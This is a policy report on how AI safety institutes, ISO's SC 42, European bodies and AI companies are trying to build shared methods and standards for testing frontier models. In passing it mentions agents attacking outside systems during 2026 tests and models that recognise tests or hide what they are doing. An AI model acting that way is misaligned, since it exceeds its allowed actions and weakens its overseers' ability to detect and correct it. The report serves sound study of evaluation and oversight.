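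These pass rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with competence. An agent that couldn't operate its tools failed a harmless task just as an unsafe agent did, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Incompetence could also make a model look safe. Canada's institute found that the smaller model resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at following instructions in Farsi. The institute expected the model to become less safe as its Farsi improved. France's institute concluded that evaluators should report each kind of task separately.

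The results also depended on the grader. Two AI graders disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were more lenient in most languages. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Institutes that relied on such graders would usually rate an agent as safer than institutes that used human annotators would.

### Broken tasks and misleading settings

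Britain's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests. They gave two open-weight models, called E and F, 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from another, Intercode, then varied the settings. The choice of benchmark mattered most, so a claim that a model "can hack" means little unless the evaluator names the test. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks but only about 11% of the Cybench tasks.

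Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39% but hardly changed Model F's results. The testers' setup may explain this difference, because they had also limited Model F's randomness through two other settings, which they left unrestricted for Model E.

The closing summary by Seah and colleagues reverses this result, naming Model F as the one whose accuracy fell. UK AISI's short public account, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake. Readers can spot it only because the full report includes the detailed results.

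Some failures were due mostly to faults in the test environment. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. In another task, which both models failed every time, an agent tried to download a file that opened normally in a web browser but was unreachable from the test environment. A more capable model might have found a way around these faults, but in a test for dangerous abilities they make a model look safer than it is. A common protocol should therefore require evaluators to show that every task can be solved.

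Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The institutes recommended trying several limits on a comparable model and setting the final one beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping. Evaluators can keep using this procedure as models change, though they would have to repeat the trial often. A fixed limit of 2.5 million would have been out of date within months, because AISI and Irregular soon found newer models that made good use of far larger budgets.

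### From principles to a guide

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus, which AISI summarised. They are broad, and few evaluators would object to them. For example, evaluators should have a clear objective, check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

The members also listed five questions on which they had not agreed:

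- whether evaluations should use risk models;
- what to prioritise when money and time are short;
- what to publish;
- how flexible a template for reports should be;
- how to test a whole AI product as well as the model inside it.

Individual members then took up some of these. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote one of a series of posts, alongside the French and Singaporean institutes and the EU AI Office. The posts give their authors' views and do not commit the other members.

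The Network's first detailed agreement followed in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is the guide to automated benchmarks, and some of its advice dates back to the joint exercises. One example is preregistration, which the three institutes in the 2024 pilot discussed after working out why their scores differed.

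The guide leaves out agent tasks, uplift studies, tests of safeguards, expert assessments and tests of how models tend to behave. Together these are the most important methods for evaluating catastrophic risk. The guide would not cover the Boston laboratory trial or the Zero Energy hacking test. No published document shows that members dropped anything to reach agreement, but automated tests are the easiest subject to agree on, because institutes can discuss them without sharing secrets or deciding how much risk is acceptable.

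The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) was more ambitious in one respect. It called for assessments that directly inform decisions about reducing risk, and suggested comparing risks with thresholds or levels of tolerance that could be set in advance. The February 2026 principles mention neither thresholds nor tolerance, and the July guide excludes the interpretation of results. Over 20 months, the members became much more specific about how to run one kind of test but made no visible progress on what should happen after a bad result.

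### Nobody has to use what they agree

Members are not required to follow the guide, which is advice for evaluators outside government. The 2024 statement had already said that members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" risk assessments.

Members' own results can therefore still be hard to compare. In May 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's agents with token caps that seem low compared with AISI's. Even a binding version of the July guide wouldn't have resolved this difference, because it doesn't cover agent tests.

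The voluntary approach does have an advantage, because a binding text would have needed the approval of an American administration that objects to foreign rules for its companies, and would probably have been vaguer or never finished. Members could keep the guide voluntary and still promise to state, with each published result, which parts they followed and why they departed from the rest. This would take little effort and would show whether anyone uses the guide.

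The guide could gain some legal weight in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use state-of-the-art methods, and the AI Office has to judge whether they do. The AI Office helped write the guide as a member of the Network, and it could treat the guide as evidence of good practice. It could then question a company for ignoring advice that the other members consider optional.

### Three routes to an international standard

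A guide that ten members have agreed on is not an international standard. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* described three ways the institutes could help produce one. It rated each on how quickly it could respond to new developments, how widely countries would accept the result, and how much technical expertise it could draw on.

| Who would write the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
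|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Tests, measurements and safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Processes that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| A wide range of countries, through the AI committee of ISO and its sister body | Low | High | Low | Terminology and technical compatibility |

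The ratings are the judgement of the paper's authors, and events since then allow a rough check.

The Network is close to the first model, but given its record, the "high" rating for responsiveness seems too high. The paper predicted that a small group of like-minded countries would work quickly, and suggested safety thresholds as a suitable subject. The Network took 20 months to produce a guide to benchmarks and has published no common thresholds. The paper did warn that most institutes would need wider mandates, more staff and political support. The American institute's priorities have since been rewritten, and it remains short of money.

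The second model has become easier in one way, because China now has an official counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It had none in 2024. But CAISI has been instructed to counter authoritarian influence and help secure American dominance of AI standards, which leaves little room for writing them jointly with China. This is unfortunate, because the paper's example has become more relevant. AI agents attacked outside systems during tests in 2026, and both countries would benefit from an agreed way of warning each other.

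The third model requires the least new diplomacy, because the committee already exists. Each country has a single national body in ISO, so an institute would usually have to advise that body. The main drawback is that the process is slow, since committees typically revise a standard only every five years. The United States has begun to prepare material for formal standards bodies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one task group in NIST's consortium will write "zero drafts" of testing standards and submit them to the standards process led by the private sector.

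The paper predicted that the three models would work side by side and that the smaller group's standards would later go to the international committee. This looks like the most realistic path for test methods. It is much less promising for thresholds, since the smaller group hasn't agreed on any.

### Should China be a member?

China attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 but was not among the Network's first members, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted at the time. The best argument for including China is that people anywhere can download its strongest open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed models at hacking. If Chinese and Western testers use different methods, they may disagree about whether such a model is dangerous, and by the time they work out why, it will be too late to recall it. Adan and colleagues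 add that wider membership would give the Network more legitimacy and make conflicting national standards less likely.

The case against full Chinese membership rests on secrecy and trust. Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can also help a rival build better systems, and tests of whether a model can help make weapons may involve classified knowledge. Companies might share less with an institute if they thought the results would reach a competitor's government. American officials suspect China of using international bodies to promote standards that favour it. If China became a full member, the United States might leave, and its companies make most of the models that the other members want to test.

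These objections are strong for tests of biological weapons risks but weak for most of what the Network has published so far. Anyone in China can already read the guide to benchmarks. Without China, the members lose the chance to compare results with Chinese testers and find out why they differ. The 2025 exercise included tasks in Mandarin, but no institute from mainland China took part.

As a compromise, Adan and colleagues suggest that Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations join as non-voting associates or observers. This seems feasible if governments tolerate it, since researchers from both countries already work together in a personal capacity on the Singapore Consensus. Repeating the 2024 pilot would be a low-risk way to start, because it used public tests and a model anyone could download.

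## How do formal standards bodies work across borders?

China is outside the Network, but it works with the United States and Britain on the committee that writes international AI standards. This committee, SC 42, belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended its meeting in Singapore in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). SC 42 has the wide membership and voting rules that the Network lacks, but it is slow and has written almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

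### How a draft becomes an international standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Companies, universities and governments take part by getting their experts onto national delegations. A project starts when enough countries vote for a proposal and offer experts. These experts write a draft in a working group, and the committee revises it until no important objection remains.

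The draft then goes to all ISO members for three months of voting and comment. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, according to ISO.

SC 42 had 45 participating countries, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford paper by Roberts and Ziosi based on 50 interviews with standards experts. If all 45 voted and nobody else did, 12 votes against would defeat a draft. ISO doesn't count abstentions, so if 15 of those countries abstained, eight votes against would be enough. Interviewees said that countries in the Global South often abstain, and that some large technology companies place experts on several national committees. Both practices make it easier for a few active participants to block a text.

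When experts don't yet agree enough for a full standard, ISO can publish a technical specification, which needs only a two-thirds vote within the committee. SC 42's main documents on testing are technical specifications.

ISO allows 18, 24 or 36 months for a project. Most of the new projects on the list that ISO (2026) circulated for August are on the 36-month timetable. If the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated, it would grow about 14-fold during an 18-month project and 200-fold during a 36-month one.

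### What SC 42 has written about testing

SC 42 had published 45 documents by April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue from the standards seller iTeh. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, and SC 42 has published separate requirements for the certifiers. According to Roberts and Ziosi, companies including Anthropic have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001.

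A certificate shows that a developer has a process for managing risk. A developer could hold one without testing whether its model helps with biological weapons, if its own risk assessment didn't require that test.

SC 42's guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, has a related weakness. It builds on ISO's general risk management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this definition includes opportunities as well as harms, whereas safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The general definition makes it easier for a company to think mainly about its own objectives.

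Most of the documents on testing are in a series numbered 42119. Part 2, which ISO (2025) sells for 159 Swiss francs, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. Testers start from a system's risks and choose methods that fit them. Other relevant projects are still under way.

| Project | Subject | Last known stage | Main limit for frontier evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42119-7 | Red-teaming any kind of AI system | Registered as a project in April 2025 | General guidance for all AI technologies |
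| 42119-8 | Testing generative AI that takes and produces text | Registered; still at that stage in June 2026 | No required quantities; no mention of weapons |
| 25568 | Guidance on risks in generative AI | Approved as a project | Scope names no particular danger |
| 26200 | Evaluating language models | Vote on the proposal closed in December 2025 | Excludes proprietary models |

The scopes come from ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, ISO, Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568* and ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26200*. The exclusion in *ISO/IEC NP 26200* would leave out the main models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

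Singapore proposed Part 8, which builds on the country's own testing toolkit, starter kit and trial programme for AI assurance, according to W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026). The full proposal, in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* from BSI, Britain's standards body, also cites the Network's first two joint testing exercises and AISI's Inspect software. So the safety institutes' work has begun to reach a formal committee, at least as background.

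Singapore proposes a document that sets objectives for a good assessment but no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts. Leaving out figures would keep the document from going out of date quickly, but two laboratories could both follow it and get different results. The proposal covers systems that exchange text with a user and limits red-teaming to attacks made through prompts, so an agent breaking into a network seems to fall largely outside its scope. The risks it names are invented facts, toxic content, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data.

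### Does any project cover catastrophic risk?

No published or pending SC 42 project seems to be about catastrophic risk or frontier models. None of the scopes in iTeh's catalogue mentions either. The red-teaming project comes closest, because SGS, a certification company, expects it to cover misuse, according to its overview *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026).

The closest document on loss of control is a specification on controllability. It covers observing an automated system's state, transferring control of it, and handling uncertainty during the transfer. This is more useful for a self-driving vehicle than for a model that recognises a test or hides what it is doing, because the main difficulty with such a model is detecting that something has gone wrong.

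In May 2026, SC 42's parent committee decided to survey its national bodies about future work (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The national bodies could use the survey to propose a project on frontier evaluation, but on a 36-month timetable, a project that started in early 2027 would finish in 2030.

The other two large international bodies have added little so far. Roberts and Ziosi found that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has concentrated on AI inside communication networks. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineers' association, has a project to establish criteria for evaluating language models. A separate project would provide trustworthiness criteria that certification schemes could use, and users would select the ones that suit their region's laws and values. Selecting criteria by region is reasonable for fairness or privacy, but a model's ability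 to help make a pathogen doesn't depend on the region.

### Europe's committee and its delays

Europe has its own AI standards committee, JTC 21, run by two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The committee missed its April 2025 deadline. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including an option to skip the final vote on a draft that had passed its public enquiry. The next month, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

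Those standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not the duties that apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act allows the Commission to request standards for these duties too, but it doesn't seem to have done so, which is why the EU's Code of Practice still serves in their place.

A harmonised standard would give developers a presumption of conformity, which the Code cannot. Regulators must presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. For a standard to have this effect, the Commission must request it, CEN or CENELEC must adopt it, and the Commission must then accept it and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An international standard therefore does not give this presumption merely because European bodies have adopted it.

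Adopting an international standard can also be slow. ISO and IEC have been adding generative AI to their basic vocabulary of AI terms, and Europe is adopting the change. The European enquiry on the 12-page draft closed in November 2025, and iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* (2025) gives March 2027 as the publication date.

### How the bodies coordinate

Standards bodies use liaisons to keep track of each other's work. An organisation in liaison with a committee can see its documents and comment, but has no vote. ISO lists the ITU, the IEEE, the OECD, the European Commission and the benchmark consortium MLCommons among SC 42's liaisons, but no safety institute. The Commission's AI Office is a member of the Network, so it may be able to bring the Network's methods to SC 42. ISO, IEC and ITU also exchange monthly lists of proposed projects, which helps them avoid duplication.

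Two agreements let Europe adopt international standards instead of writing its own. The Vienna Agreement links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement links IEC with CENELEC. Under both, one body can lead the drafting, and both bodies vote on the same text in parallel. Once a text becomes a European standard, every national member of CEN and CENELEC must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

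This saves a good deal of work when the international text fits European law, but it often hasn't fitted the AI Act. Roberts and Ziosi report that JTC 21 will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, but that others were inadequate for the Act. One difficulty is that the definition of risk described above refers to an organisation's objectives, while the Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights.

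The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. Governments can depart from them where those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and Roberts and Ziosi note that these broad exceptions lead to divergence in practice. Preventing mass casualties would be easy to defend as such an aim. The agreement covers only goods, and it is unclear whether a model that customers reach over the internet counts as one.

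A guide from the Network would have trouble qualifying as an international standard under these rules. The WTO's committee on technical barriers expects an international standards body to be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, but the Network has only ten members. SC 42 easily meets this requirement, but it has no standard for frontier AI that governments could use.

### A Singapore test in front of a European regulator

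Countries can accept each other's tests without having the same rules. Under a mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's requirements, and the importing country accepts the result. Accreditation bodies have a less formal arrangement. They check one another's work, so that results from a laboratory accredited in one country are more likely to be trusted in another.

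Suppose a laboratory in Singapore finds that a new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and the developer includes this result in the safety report it sends to the EU's AI Office. Several conditions would have to hold before the AI Office could safely rely on the result.

| Condition | How it stands now |
|---|---|
| The laboratory tested the version on sale in Europe, with the fewest safeguards and tools at least as good as the product's | The developer can arrange this |
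| The test matches an attacker and a danger in the developer's own risk scenarios | Possible, but a test based on Singapore's ISO proposal probably wouldn't |
| The method is rigorous enough for the EU's Code | The AI Office would have to judge, since no standard method exists |
| The laboratory is skilled in hacking evaluations and doesn't depend on the developer | Accreditors usually check a laboratory for particular methods, and here they have no agreed one to check |
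| The AI Office can examine the logs and sample outputs | Contracts or another government's secrecy rules could prevent it |
| The result is still valid | New tools, larger token budgets or changes to the model could overturn it |
| The EU and Singapore have agreed to recognise such tests | No agreement covering frontier models seems to exist |

The condition about method is the hardest to meet. In the Network's 2024 pilot, Singapore's institute found the error in its mathematics score only by comparing code with other institutes. A regulator with only the report could not have made that comparison.

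The AI Office could use a good Singaporean test as evidence without any agreement between governments, because the Code's requirements for outside evaluators concern their skill and independence, not where they work. But it could also set the result aside and order a new test, whereas an agreement would require it to accept the result. The AI Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with their country, but frontier models fall under a separate part of the Act.

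Even then, Europe would have accepted only a measurement, and could still set a different limit from Singapore's.

### Should formal bodies leave the frontier alone?

Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where experts already agree, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster institutions. A formal standard might require a developer to choose tests suited to its risks, document them and have someone review the results. A safety institute or an industry consortium would specify the tests and could replace them as models improved. Roberts and Ziosi want standards bodies to form partnerships with these faster institutions, and found that the bodies' existing ties with safety institutes were weak.

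Newer organisations could displace the formal standards bodies, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO's rival standards mostly failed. But companies had to agree on internet standards for their equipment to work together. A company's AI model works without a common safety test, so outside pressure is needed to make companies adopt one. Formal bodies already have links to governments and certifiers that can apply this pressure.

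The other alternative is to speed up ISO, which already has a fast track and a procedure for approving finished specifications from outside organisations. Roberts and Ziosi reply that these routes are still slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

Their evidence comes from a case study of fairness in language models, which they don't present as representative. Some of it applies poorly to catastrophic risk. Interviewees doubted that one international standard could settle what counts as fair, and one pointed out that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. Whether a model can break into a particular network is a more factual question. But setting a threshold still requires a value judgment, which is an argument against leaving thresholds to either kind of body.

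A stronger objection is that the division of labour could leave the formal standard with little content. If the standard requires only "suitable" tests, whoever specifies those tests has most of the power and isn't bound by ISO's voting rules. Consortia may be no more balanced than ISO. One interviewee contrasted ISO's well-paid industry experts, who work 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. Safety institutes also depend on their governments, so a standard that relied on the American institute's published tests could have gone without updates after the White House intervened in 2026.

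The proposal still fits what evaluators know if applied to parts of an evaluation rather than whole subjects. Calculating a margin of error, keeping full logs and identifying the model version are well-understood practices, and SC 42 could standardise them now. The choice of hacking range or token budget would go in a separate document with an expiry date.

### Appia and the layer in between

Some companies are trying to build the layer between general standards and detailed tests. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation for this purpose on 17 June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard. Appia plans two sets of free specifications. One will set out what standards and laws require of each company in the supply chain, and the other will set out how an assessor can check that the company meets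 those requirements.

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on OpenAI's model. OpenAI would show once that the model meets the criteria for models, and the bank would reuse that evidence and provide new evidence only for what it had added. Appia calls this "evidence pass-through". It would spare thousands of OpenAI's customers from repeating tests they are poorly equipped to run.

For catastrophic risk, the developer should test whether a model can help with weapons, because it can remove the safeguards and a customer such as a bank can't. But a customer may make the model more capable by giving it new tools or training it further, and the developer's evidence would then no longer apply to the modified model. The specifications would need to state which changes require a new test.

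The Appia Foundation is still drafting its specifications, and they may not extend to catastrophic risk, since its director introduced the work with examples about loans, schools and jobs. OpenAI, however, expects Appia to turn emerging practices for frontier AI into open specifications. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents this as a way for national institutions to trust one another's work. OpenAI also takes part in SC 42 now, although Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had described the company as largely absent from formal standards work.

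The Appia foundation says that meeting its criteria would be "a technical result, not a legal status", so a regulator could still reach a different conclusion. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* objects that the founders are writing rules they will have to follow themselves. The members also include an insurer and firms that assess AI systems, which have a commercial interest in the criteria being widely adopted. Appia plans an advisory board with academics, governments and civil society, but the foundation's members write the criteria.

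That text could also become an international standard. The Linux Foundation has already done this with a format for listing software components, using ISO and IEC's procedure for outside specifications. If Appia takes the same route, the national bodies' vote may be the first point at which anyone outside Appia's membership can reject its criteria.

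## Who should write the standards, and is it too early?

In the summer of 2026, as Appia was starting work, the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue over who should draft the rules for testing frontier models. Google DeepMind's chief executive wanted a body funded mainly by industry, Anthropic's wanted a federal agency that could keep a model off the market, and Meta's doubted that companies needed to coordinate at all.

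### What the companies proposed

On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American standards body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. The brokerage industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the new body to develop tests for hacking, biological and other dangers, and to replace outdated tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. A month is enough for automated tests and simulated network attacks, but not for a laboratory trial like the one in Boston.

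OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without the government oversight in the original plan and hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The authority's name is tentative. No established outlet seems to have reported a launch by early December, so the authority is best treated as still planned.

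Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified third parties test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

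The detailed version, a framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. It offers several ways to block or deter a dangerous model and says governments could start with a lighter one. Under one option, the agency could act only on specific grounds other than its own view of the risk, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a significant risk of catastrophe remained.

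OpenAI's June blueprint would legally require the US institute, CAISI, to test the most capable models, but would not have it approve or block them, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

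On 21 September, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on shared technical standards (*Building standards for the next phase of AI*). Safety institutes would agree on common benchmarks, ways to measure how far AI is automating AI research, and severity levels for incidents (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*). Each country would decide whether to write the results into law (Exame, *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global*, 2026). OpenAI has also committed to seeking mandatory national requirements from Congress (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026), so it doesn't object to binding rules as such.

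*Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to act safely on its own. He was objecting to the joint slowdown Amodei had just called for, not to standards in general. Two weeks later Meta signed the White House Accord, whose signatories are to meet regularly to establish standards.

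| Proposal | Scope | Funding | Power over releases | Open and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Models that reach benchmark thresholds set by the body | Mostly industry | None at first; later, a pass required for the US market | Covered, whatever their origin |
| Planned Standards Authority | Testing before release, incident reports, certifying auditors | No details public; FINRA, its model, lives on industry money | Not set out | Not set out |
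| Amodei and Anthropic | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Government or pooled money for evaluators | Options include fines, bans and restrictions, perhaps only through a court | The same tests for all sufficiently capable models; no ban on open ones |
| OpenAI, September | Capabilities, automated AI research, incidents | Presumably the institutes' own budgets | None, unless a country legislates | Favours US–China dialogue |
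| Zuckerberg | Each company decides | Each company pays its own way | The company's own, with liability afterwards | No separate rule |

### What FINRA got right and wrong

FINRA's history offers some support for self-regulation. In 2002 its predecessor began making dealers report their corporate bond trades so that it could publish the prices. Economists found that investors' trading costs fell substantially once they could see what others had paid. The rule made dealers give up secrecy they had profited from, although the SEC had pressed for the change.

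FINRA's predecessor also missed a large fraud. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned it about certificates of deposit sold by the Stanford group. FINRA's review later found that staff had held back partly because they doubted that securities law covered the certificates. The scheme collapsed in 2009, and investors lost billions of dollars. An AI body that reviewed models only before release could make a similar mistake, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

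FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can expel them. The planned authority could refuse to certify a developer, but without legal backing it could not stop the developer from selling. Getting that backing may not be simple, because according to Fortune (2026) the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them.

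Supervision also gives a self-regulator some protection against antitrust claims. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Three competitors who agreed to one privately would take a considerable legal risk, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions.

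### What aviation got right and wrong

American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed dozens of people. Certification is only part of the reason, along with pilot training, air traffic control and the habit of reporting near misses. Certification also relies on a long record of how wings and engines fail, and AI evaluators don't have a comparable record.

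The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA had the power to refuse the aircraft. An AI agency with similar powers and a staff as small as CAISI's would probably have to rely on developers in the same way.

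A federal agency also answers to politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The order for CAISI to stop publishing its assessments gives this argument some support. To address this concern, Anthropic proposes limiting the grounds on which the agency could act, requiring it to treat equally capable models equally, and letting developers appeal quickly to a court.

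Because these limits would bar an agency from using its own assessment, it could not act on a danger that a qualified evaluator with enough time and access had missed, even if the agency's own tests had found it. Much would then depend on the choice of evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for a lenient one and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random, especially when the stakes are high.

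### Would the companies write rules they already meet?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He thinks everyone accepts that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect.

One risk of capture is that the rules would be too soft on the companies that wrote them. For example, a standard based only on what the biology thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have in common wouldn't specify a test score.

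The rules might also be too expensive for smaller developers. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.25% for one earning $20 billion. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Amodei, quoted in Fortune (2026), said Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Such exemptions protect start-ups, but they do little for a challenger that has just reached the frontier and would suddenly face the full cost.

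The argument for letting companies write the standards is that they understand the models best. They know what went into training, they have the computing power, and they employ many of the people who can test frontier models well. The 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous it can be when a regulator knows much less than the company it regulates.

But outsiders have produced some of the most informative tests. Britain's AISI built the Zero Energy network, and CAISI showed that DeepSeek V4 was further behind than its developer's chosen benchmarks implied. OpenAI's own *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the US government has capabilities "that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical and biological weapons. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to make them supply models, information and staff time,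 but a much weaker reason to let them vote on the pass mark.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose a division along these lines. Two of the three are former chief AI officials, one at the National Security Agency and one at NIST. They would fund standards-writing entirely with non-industry money, have companies fund shared testing tools, and leave the evaluations to institutions that serve the public interest. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

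The worry about industry money comes from the credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers pay these agencies for ratings, and the agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving public members a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that these members' own conflicts of interest can shift over time. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Hassabis's board as having an independent majority, although in his essay he promises only that it would include independent experts.

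A complete ban on using industry money to write standards seems too strict, given how little public money CAISI receives. A compulsory levy would also come from the companies, but they couldn't threaten to stop paying it.

The planned authority's first standard will be good evidence of whether its founders have captured it. Requiring the 20 business days for outside testers that the EU's Code suggests would be evidence against capture, because OpenAI would have to give testers such as Apollo much more time. If the rules placed no burden on the founders and none of their models ever failed, Gomez's charge would look right. Company and outside teams could test the expertise argument by searching the same model for a hidden ability, with equal access.

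### Can customers and courts do the job?

One advantage of Zuckerberg's view is that companies can act on it immediately. He says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. He also wants more independent evaluators (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

The commercial incentive he describes is that people won't use agents that ignore their instructions. This gives companies a reason to prevent some kinds of loss of control, but not misuse, because a model that helped a terrorist would be following its user's instructions, and most of the people harmed would not be customers.

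Liability should help with that, but it comes late. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, without admitting wrongdoing. Any company would notice a sum that large, but the settlement came long after children had started using the products. After a biological attack, victims would also have to show that the model's help had made a difference, and evaluators struggle to answer that marginal-risk question even in a controlled trial.

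A single delay at Meta, as described by Meta itself, is weak evidence for Zuckerberg's case. The case would be stronger if companies repeatedly delayed models on safety grounds while competitors released theirs, and if insurers or courts made careless developers pay more.

### Open models and Chinese developers

Hassabis and Amodei both want the same tests for open and closed models, wherever they come from, but the details of their proposals could let some dangerous models through.

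Hassabis would define frontier models by benchmark thresholds and update those thresholds as AI improves. If the thresholds rise with the best models, an open-weight model that trails them by six months may never count as frontier, even if it has the abilities that caused concern six months earlier. The body would also need a fixed threshold based on dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's June framework has a different gap, because it would not cover a developer that earned little, spent $800 million a year on research and gave its model away, however capable that model was. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. In a July statement on open models, published by Anthropic, Amodei went further and called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models.

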